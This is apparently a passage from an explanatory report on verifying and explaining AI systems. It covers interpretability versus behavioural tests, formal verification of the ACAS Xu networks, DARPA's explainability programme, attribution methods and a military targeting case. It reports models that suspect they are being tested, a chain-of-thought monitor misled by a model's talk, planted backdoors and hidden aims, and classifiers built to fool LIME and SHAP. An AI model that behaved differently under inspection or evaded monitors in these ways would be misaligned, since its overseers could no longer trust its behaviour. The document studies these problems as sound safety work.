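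Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. He accepts that behaviour can mislead, but thinks people apply this scepticism unevenly. The tools for reading internals are also error-prone, superposition makes the internals harder to interpret, and nobody knows how to show that a bad aim is absent. He doubts that, without a breakthrough, either behavioural tests or interpretability will become highly reliable for systems much more capable than people.

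Nanda suggests combining many imperfect checks, including tests that tempt a model to misbehave and monitoring of its chain of thought, and values interpretability because it may fail where the others don't. If two checks each miss 30% of bad models and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, but if both miss the same models, the second adds nothing. This is a sound argument for using both, but someone has to measure how much their misses overlap. Chain-of-thought monitoring can also fail, as it did when Mythos 5's talk of simulations misled Anthropic's monitor.

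Later work partly supports each of them. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its pre-release checks of Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model suspected it was being tested even when it didn't say so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if the tool was detecting real suspicion. Examining the model's words alone would not have revealed this, which is Amodei's point.

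On the other side, Nanda co-wrote the study by Minder and colleagues, which gives a reason to discount successes on planted models. The null result from Karvonen and colleagues is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, because Karvonen did the research on Anthropic's fellowship programme and the other three authors work there. They note that Anthropic mostly hedges when it cites these tools in its own reports on new models.

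As of December 2026, the evidence supports Nanda's view on reliability. The tools have found things that other methods missed, but no published result shows them coming close to reliably detecting most problems, and Amodei's target year of 2027 is only weeks away. A convincing demonstration would include models with and without planted aims, let an opponent choose how to hide those aims, and not let the auditors know which layer to read.

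## ACAS Xu and what can be proved about a neural network

Formal verification can prove that a specified failure never happens within a specified range of inputs, although auditors can't show that a model has no hidden objective. For almost ten years, researchers have tested verification methods on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft.

### A table too big for the aircraft

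ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to score every possible instruction in millions of situations, and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The latest versions of one manufacturer's flight computer have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

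The system uses seven inputs, which describe its own aircraft and a nearby one, the intruder.

| Input | Symbol | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ | feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | θ | radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | ψ | radians |
| Own speed | v_own | feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | v_int | feet per second |
| Time until the two aircraft are at the same height | τ | seconds |
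| Previous advisory | | |

ACAS Xu chooses the lowest-scoring of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second).

To save memory, researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each of these 45 networks takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 units, or about 13,000 parameters. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. The networks imitate an early prototype, and the certified system still uses tables.

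*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks did as well as the table in simulated encounters. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the table, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the table 92–99% of the time when its answer was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of the time when it called for a turn, which is when its advice matters most. The two findings may be compatible, since a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts as a disagreement but might still prevent a collision.

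### Safety properties as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. Three of them are below.

| In words | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A distant and much slower intruder is no reason to score "clear of conflict" badly | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
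| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | "Strong right" has the lowest score |

Testing can't establish any of these, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and there is always another input between two that have passed.

### How a prover covers every input

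A prover is a program that searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's "if" conditions but breaks its "then" condition. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. A prover is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it can confirm every true one.

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose highest and lowest values over a range are easy to calculate. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and the prover has to cover every piece.

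Take a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. The method that requires the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a range for each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

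These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The output could reach 2 only if the first unit produced 2, which requires x = 2, and the second produced 0, which requires x to be at most 1. No value of x meets both conditions, but interval bounds don't account for the two units sharing an input.

The remedy is to split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1.
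- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, and two short calculations have proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

Splitting becomes slow because every unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical provers avoid most of the cases because many units stay on or stay off over a limited range of inputs, and tighter bounds can settle others without a split.

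### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex, the prover that Katz and colleagues built, adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only if five repairs haven't fixed it. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the rest.

The researchers tried 171 combinations of network and property. They proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The first property listed took nearly 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and it remained undecided for four of the 45 networks.

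One failure exposed a real fault in the network. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or indicate that the conflict is over. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the table's. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

The other 35 counterexamples concerned the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. This rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks the researchers checked. They judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour their previous advice. When a prover finds a counterexample, people still have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

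### The provers of 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this year's edition of an annual contest, in which thirteen provers took part, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest included 186 ACAS Xu cases based on the same ten properties. Three provers settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and many cases took only a few seconds. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

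The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The winning prover, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. But these properties are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Most image properties concern a single picture and hold if its label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

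Even properties like this are hard to prove for networks that resist larger changes. One benchmark used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and the best prover settled 38 of its 60 cases. One of the six, which sorts small pictures into ten kinds of object, had to withstand changes of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. It labels 57% of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of them all that the correct label survives every such change. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these pictures right, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. It also doesn't cover the 5% changes in the earlier linear example of adversarial inputs.

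Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the contest had only about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. A prover called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this result is somewhat suspect. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the false properties, so a prover that wrongly answered "true" would lose few points there, and ACT lost points for ten wrong answers elsewhere. No network in the contest was close to the size of the largest language models.

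### When the proof itself is wrong

Eight of the thirteen provers, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that the organisers penalised. Many of the penalties were for clerical errors. A prover called Agate lost points 955 times, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. Rounding is a less obvious and more worrying source of error.

Most provers reason about exact numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In single-precision arithmetic, a common format for neural networks,

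(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the 1 disappears in rounding, while

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Two computers running the same network may add up a unit's inputs in different orders and get slightly different outputs. If a property holds by only a tiny margin, that difference can make it fail. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this problem for networks in use.

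An adversary can look for such gaps. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that violate what a complete prover has certified, and a way to construct networks that cause another type of prover to give wrong results. A dishonest supplier could use the second method to sell a faulty network with a convincing certificate.

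Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a property with a margin, or by using a prover that allows for rounding, as the third-placed PyRAT does on ordinary processors. The contest's organisers now run every reported counterexample through one fixed version of the network software. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable but leaves them dependent on the software.

### The network and the aircraft together

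A correct proof about one advisory may also have little to do with avoiding collisions. The proof of the second property in the table shows that the network won't announce "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, at most 1,800 feet away, and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. By then it is too late to turn. Even if the aircraft using the network began a strong turn at once, it would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and anything closer than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

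To prove that aircraft stay apart, researchers have to analyse the network together with the motion it causes over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified systems. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then attempted it for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

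Their method works backwards from collisions. It takes every way the two aircraft could end up within 500 feet of each other and calculates where they could have been one second earlier. It then checks whether the networks would have given the advisory that leads from there to the collision. It repeats these steps until no earlier position is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. A path traced back to that distance is a complete route from a safe start to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

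They found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred with the original networks and no rounding. In some, a slow aircraft couldn't get out of the way of a fast intruder. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another collision at 964 feet per second when the aircraft used the original networks.

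Random testing would probably have missed that one. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 had none. After a batch with no collisions, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below two in a million, but only for random encounters. The method also did not cover hostile flying, and Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly fail if a faster intruder manoeuvres to hit the aircraft.

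### What aviation regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published initial guidance on learned components. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, a developer should:

- add stages for training the model, checking how it learned and verifying the result to the usual development process;
- put a number on how far performance on the training data will carry over to new data;
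- verify the model against a formal specification;
- show that it behaves stably across all the conditions it is meant for, including rare and extreme ones.

Statistical testing alone doesn't meet these objectives. Developers have shown that some learned systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can satisfy existing aviation rules up to level C, which covers failures with major consequences. Systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic need new methods, and an industry standard for them, AS6983, is still in development.

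Christensen and colleagues propose a "safety net" for collision avoidance. They compare a network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In their best designs, the network is right at 97% or more of the grid points. For a simplified horizontal system, the network and list together are almost a thousand times smaller than the full table and agree with it at every grid point, but the check doesn't cover the values between those points.

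A safety net corrects every known mistake, unlike the run-time assurance used on the X-62A, which enforces a few limits. Boniol and colleagues do without a network. They compress the table without loss into a decision diagram, which merges repeated patterns, and they report that it runs fast enough on small onboard computers. If that works for a full system, it is the better choice because there is no network to explain.

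Both solutions require a table that already contains an accepted answer for every situation. A developer of a system that picks out targets in drone footage has no such table.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Each input to ACAS Xu is a physical quantity, so an engineer can express "close by and approaching from the left" as five ranges. But nobody can write inequalities about pixels that hold only for pictures of a school, and for all of them. Such inequalities could identify schools without a neural network.

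Researchers have two ways around this, and both narrow the guarantee. One is to have a person label a picture, then prove that the network keeps that label when the picture changes slightly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² versions of the picture, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, and no attacker can change the label by choosing among them. But the proof doesn't extend to the same school from another side, under snow or with a tarpaulin over its roof. In one of the contest's benchmarks, for indoor robots, the properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

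The other way is to use a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one benchmark, this network generates an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at a chosen distance, so the property to be proved can refer to distance again. The second network is itself opaque, and the proof covers only the images it can generate, which leaves out camouflaged vehicles if it can't generate them.

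Even when a network's inputs are physical quantities, a proof about the network doesn't show that those inputs are accurate. If an enemy makes the sensor report an intruder at 50,000 feet instead of 5,000, the network may give the advice its proof guarantees, and the aircraft may still collide.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. They argue that AI in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that developers should bear the burden of proving safety above some level of risk or capability.

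Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of the approach. Its world model is a set of equations for turning aircraft, its specification is a separation of at least 500 feet, and its verifier searches backwards from collisions. Even with such a simple model and small networks, the analysis mostly found failures. Finding them was useful, which is a fair argument for the approach.

The approach is much harder to apply to a model that advises a government in a crisis. The world model would have to predict how a rival government reacts to a threat, and the specification would have to define an acceptable outcome, which experts on nuclear strategy can't agree on. If the world model includes uncertainty, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. But somebody has to supply the model's probabilities, and an adversary will try to make the unlikely cases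 happen. For now, the approach looks most promising for narrow systems that act on well-understood machinery.

AI may make proofs take much less work to produce. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create a prover called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 contest, scoring 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 in the main track. It had no penalised answers, while the winner had at least one.

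People needn't trust or understand an AI-written prover if it outputs a proof that a small independent program can check step by step. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs whenever a prover reports that a property holds. The same safeguard works for proofs that an AI writes directly. But the checker doesn't test whether a proof's assumptions hold in practice. A valid proof that an aircraft avoids every intruder that flies straight would pass the check, but it wouldn't guarantee that the aircraft avoids an enemy pilot who turns.

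## DARPA's explainable AI programme and whether explanations help people judge

Nobody can state a property whose proof would show that a network is picking the right items for an intelligence analyst to investigate. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, instead sought systems that would explain their output, so that users could decide whether to act on it.

Early on, the programme's manager, David Gunning, met US intelligence analysts who used machine learning to keep up with large volumes of data. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, Gunning recalls one whose software recommended items to look into. She had to put her name to any recommendation that went forward, and people would blame her, not the algorithm, if it was a mistake. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that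 these algorithms often raise false alarms. DARPA wanted explanations that would show such an analyst why the software had chosen an item and when it was likely to fail.

### What the teams built

Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed the network so that its parts would be easier to interpret. Raytheon BBN matched single units to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify the answer "bicycle". Other teams used models with a more readable structure, such as decision trees. Still others treated the network as a black box and experimented with its inputs, as Charles River Analytics did to build a causal model of what changed an AI's actions. A group at Berkeley planned to train a second network to write explanations for the first, although the second network would also be opaque.

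Some of the tools were useful for other purposes. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Gunning's successor, Turek, describes one that helps people inspect image classifiers for backdoors. People using it did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. The work also showed that attackers don't need the exact trigger, so they could exploit a backdoor that somebody else had planted. Another tool compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network had relied on in training, and corrected some mistakes, raising accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

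### Telling judgement from persuasion

DARPA's evaluation plan measured whether users liked an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Teams compared users who had explanations with users who had none.

Task performance alone can mislead. In a hypothetical case, an analyst accepts or rejects 100 of a system's recommendations. Normally 80 of them are right, but an adversary who has learned to fool the system reduces that to 40.

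| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions, 80 right | Correct decisions, 40 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 60 + 10 = 70 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 95% | 76 + 1 = 77 | 38 + 3 = 41 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 25% | 72 + 15 = 87 | 36 + 45 = 81 |

The persuasive explanation makes the analyst accept nearly everything. This looks like progress in an ordinary trial because the software is usually right, but the analyst would do better against the adversary with no explanation. A trial should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

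About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but Turek's summary doesn't give the two acceptance rates, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from better judgement.

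*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' retrospective, is fairly frank about what didn't work. DARPA had asked the psychologists for a computational model of explanation, but this proved "a bridge too far", and they produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also planned to test the teams on common problems, but then let them work on a variety of their own, so the results can't show which method is best. The organisers found no universal solution and concluded that measuring the effect of an explanation still needed much more work.

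The choice of participants is another weakness. In the first phase, most teams recruited online workers or college students, who had much less to lose from a mistake than the analyst who had to sign her name.

### What helped users find flaws

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that a team at Oregon State University ran for the programme, in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations. The others saw maps of what the AI was attending to, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both. Only the group with both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than the group with neither. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one decision to another, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

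The team then borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Users had to say what they thought the AI should do next, watch what it did, explain why, and suggest changes. In a later experiment, everyone saw the same explanations but only some followed this procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the AI's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The gain therefore came from the procedure, which made people commit to a view before they saw the AI's choice. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) reports that the results impressed DARPA, which extended the team's funding by a year.

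The Charles River team (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar, as described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. The AI appeared to dodge enemies skilfully, but their explanation tool produced no sensible reasons for its moves. The tool seemed to be broken, but after a lot of debugging the team began to suspect the AI instead. They removed enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and each time the score plummeted. The AI had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so it would have been convincing but false to explain a turn as an attempt to avoid an enemy.

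Druce and colleagues also report the programme's best evidence that explanations can help people reject bad help from an AI. Players of a small StarCraft II game could hand half of their soldiers to an AI that the team had designed to fail in about a third of the rounds. One of its hidden faults appeared when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After studying explanations, players got better at choosing when to use the AI, and their scores improved. Some lured enemies out of the corner that triggered the fault. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

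These faults were simple, deliberately planted rules, and an experimenter guided each player through the explanations. KataGo's trouble with rings is much harder to describe. Some players also rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. This is worrying because a system's worst mistakes may be ones that no human would make.

Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions. This result is less favourable, although AI models made the predictions, not people.

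### Giving each input a share of the output

Many explanation tools use attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. For a picture, this often produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest version measures how fast the score for a label such as "tank" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

LIME, a tool from 2016, needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, explain that it looks for the formula with the lowest value of

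sum of [closeness to the original × (network's output − formula's output)²] + penalty for complexity

The weights in that formula are the explanation. They describe the network only near one input, much as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve.

Shapley values come from game theory, and a popular tool called SHAP estimates them. The method starts from a baseline in which all inputs are absent, then adds them one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

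Suppose an air-defence system uses radar and camera detections to output 1 for an alarm or 0 for no alarm. One version needs both detections to raise the alarm (an AND rule), while another needs at least one (an OR rule). In this case both detections are present, so both versions raise the alarm.

| Order | AND: radar adds | AND: camera adds | OR: radar adds | OR: camera adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
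| Radar, then camera | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera, then radar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The explanations are identical, but the systems have opposite weaknesses. If an enemy hides from the camera, the AND system's output drops from 1 to 0, while the OR system still raises the alarm. An enemy who wants to cause false alarms has to fool both of the AND system's sensors but only one of the OR system's. An officer who reads "radar one half, camera one half" can't tell which system is in use, but could find out by rerunning the case with the camera detection removed.

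### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. Plain gradients and GradCAM gave clearly different maps. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps even when the network's learning was gone. With some other methods, the map's values changed but the outline of a bird in the picture was still visible, so a person might not have noticed anything wrong.

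The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some of their maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A map that highlights the outline of a tank may therefore show only that the picture contains a tank.

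Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of classifier. The classifier's maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a map can depend on the parameters and still be wrong about them.

### Models built to look innocent

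LIME and SHAP have a weakness that a dishonest supplier can exploit. The altered copies they feed to a model tend to look unlike real data, so the model can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built classifiers in three parts:

1. A biased rule, which judged criminal defendants purely by race.
2. An innocent rule, which used a feature unrelated to race.
3. A detector, which applied the biased rule to real cases and the innocent rule to altered copies.

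They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants and ran similar tests on crime statistics and on loans, where the biased rule used sex. LIME ranked the innocent feature as most important in every case for the defendants and the crime statistics, and in 91% of cases for the loans. SHAP failed to rank the sensitive feature as most important in 84% to 100% of cases. The classifiers that fooled LIME still gave the biased answer on every real case, but those that fooled SHAP did so on only 75% to 91%.

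This resembles the problem of models that behave differently when they detect a test, but here someone built in the difference deliberately. A weapons supplier could use the same method to hide a network's reliance on something it should ignore. Researchers have proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but an inspector should also test the model on real cases that the supplier hasn't seen, with changes that could occur in practice.

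### A theorem about attributions

Even for a model that was not designed to mislead, an attribution may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. First, the shares assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Second, if a model adds together separate effects of its inputs, each input's share must depend only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, both have these properties.

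Suppose two models each have one input, and both output 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 5. The input must get the same attribution in both, 1 − 0 = 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs to 2 at an input of 3 and then falls back to 1 at 5. Raising the input slightly above 5 increases the first model's output but may well lower the second's.

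Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any reasonably flexible type of model, including ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For the least favourable models,

chance of being right when it rises + chance of being right when it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin.

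The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions can work well for simple models such as linear ones. But when the researchers trained networks on eight real datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and suggests attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead.

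Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model many times with the relevant input changed. Removing the camera detection followed this approach, as did the prompt edits that explained why Gemma misread the function. This is less elegant than a coloured map, but it tests the specific claim one wants to check.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more broadly that tools such as LIME blur the line between correlation and causation. The criticism is fair when people treat an attribution as a fact about the world. If a network relies on road traffic to predict an attack, it doesn't follow that traffic causes attacks. But LIME changes a model's inputs and measures how the output changes, so it can provide some causal evidence about the model itself, at least near the case in question.

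### Consistency as a minimum standard

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output, so there is nothing to compare an attribution with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose checking for consistency instead. A single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. In symbols, if *d′* measures how far apart two cases are and *d* how far apart their explanations are, then

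*d′* < ε ⇒ *d* < δ, and *d′* > ε′ ⇒ *d* > δ′

where people choose the four limits to suit the task. The same should hold for similar and different models. Once several methods have passed, they should also agree with one another about the case at hand, and they shouldn't agree when they are explaining different things.

Popular explanation methods already break the rule that different models need different explanations. Some maps persisted when a model's parameters were randomised, and the AND and OR systems received identical shares. Schuster and Boge also cite work in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

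Comparing methods could catch some deception too, since Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. But a supplier who knows which methods an inspector will use can try to fool all of them. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations may still be wrong, and nobody has measured how often explanations that meet their criteria are correct. The criteria are therefore more useful for rejecting an explanation than for accepting one.

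### Models simple enough to read

In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise the argument, an explanation added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and may present correlations instead of the original computation. Schuster and Boge mention one of Rudin's examples, in which nearly identical saliency maps accompany two radically different predictions. An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, and the user doesn't know whether the missing part matters, whereas with an interpretable model the user can see the rule itself.

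The usual reply is that readable models can't do every task. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) had already argued that, almost by definition, no clear-cut method can accomplish the tasks people use AI for. That argument is convincing for drone footage, but much less so when the inputs are a few dozen meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age and record or an aircraft's speed and height.

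DARPA also assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. But Gunning and Aha call their well-known graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that it illustrates the idea rather than plotting measurements. In their retrospective, the organisers report that explainability sometimes improved performance. Druce and colleagues add that a simpler, less capable AI may be a better partner because people can learn when to rely on it.

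Rudin's case is therefore strongest as a rule that anyone who proposes an opaque model for a decision that could kill people should first show that a readable one does worse, and by how much. Opacity is poor protection against attack, as KataGo's attackers showed when they beat it without seeing its parameters, though an enemy who steals a model can find its weak points more easily if it is readable.

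### Checking signals of nuclear activity

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, want explanations from AI systems that help detect nuclear explosions and weapons development, which are so rare that there is very little data about them. PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021) quotes the scientist Mark Greaves as saying that a system should at least explain its conclusions so that people can check them and use their own expertise to make up for gaps in its training.

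PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) describes a program that sorted photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves. The program failed badly on new pictures, and explanation tools then helped show that it had learned to tell indoor backgrounds from outdoor ones. Researchers with only a handful of real nuclear events to test on might never see such a failure, so they have more reason to check what their network relies on.

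PNNL's experts are also unusually well placed to do this. Emily Mace, a scientist there, looks through thousands of signals for the few that might indicate nuclear activity. She uses features such as pulse shape, timing and duration to tell an unknown radioactive source from cosmic rays, electrical noise or radon. If an explanation showed that a network had relied on which detector recorded the signal rather than on any of these features, she would have good reason to reject its answer.

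Neither of PNNL's articles reports an experiment on whether explanations improved such decisions, and the tools may highlight a sensible feature that the network didn't use. But an expert like Mace can judge a signal without using the network and, given time, can change the input to see whether the output changes. Someone who has a minute to approve a recommendation and no other source of information can't make either check.

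## The Minab school strike and human approval of AI-assisted targets

Officers who approve targets in a fast air campaign may have only minutes for each one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted program that combines intelligence and proposes targets. Maven's role in the attack is still disputed, but most accounts put much of the blame on outdated information that nobody had checked properly.

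### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), in a building that had once belonged to the base. A UN fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first missile struck the lower floor during the school morning. Shortly afterwards, the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

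The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), so the school was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its findings aren't binding, and the US government did not answer its requests for information.

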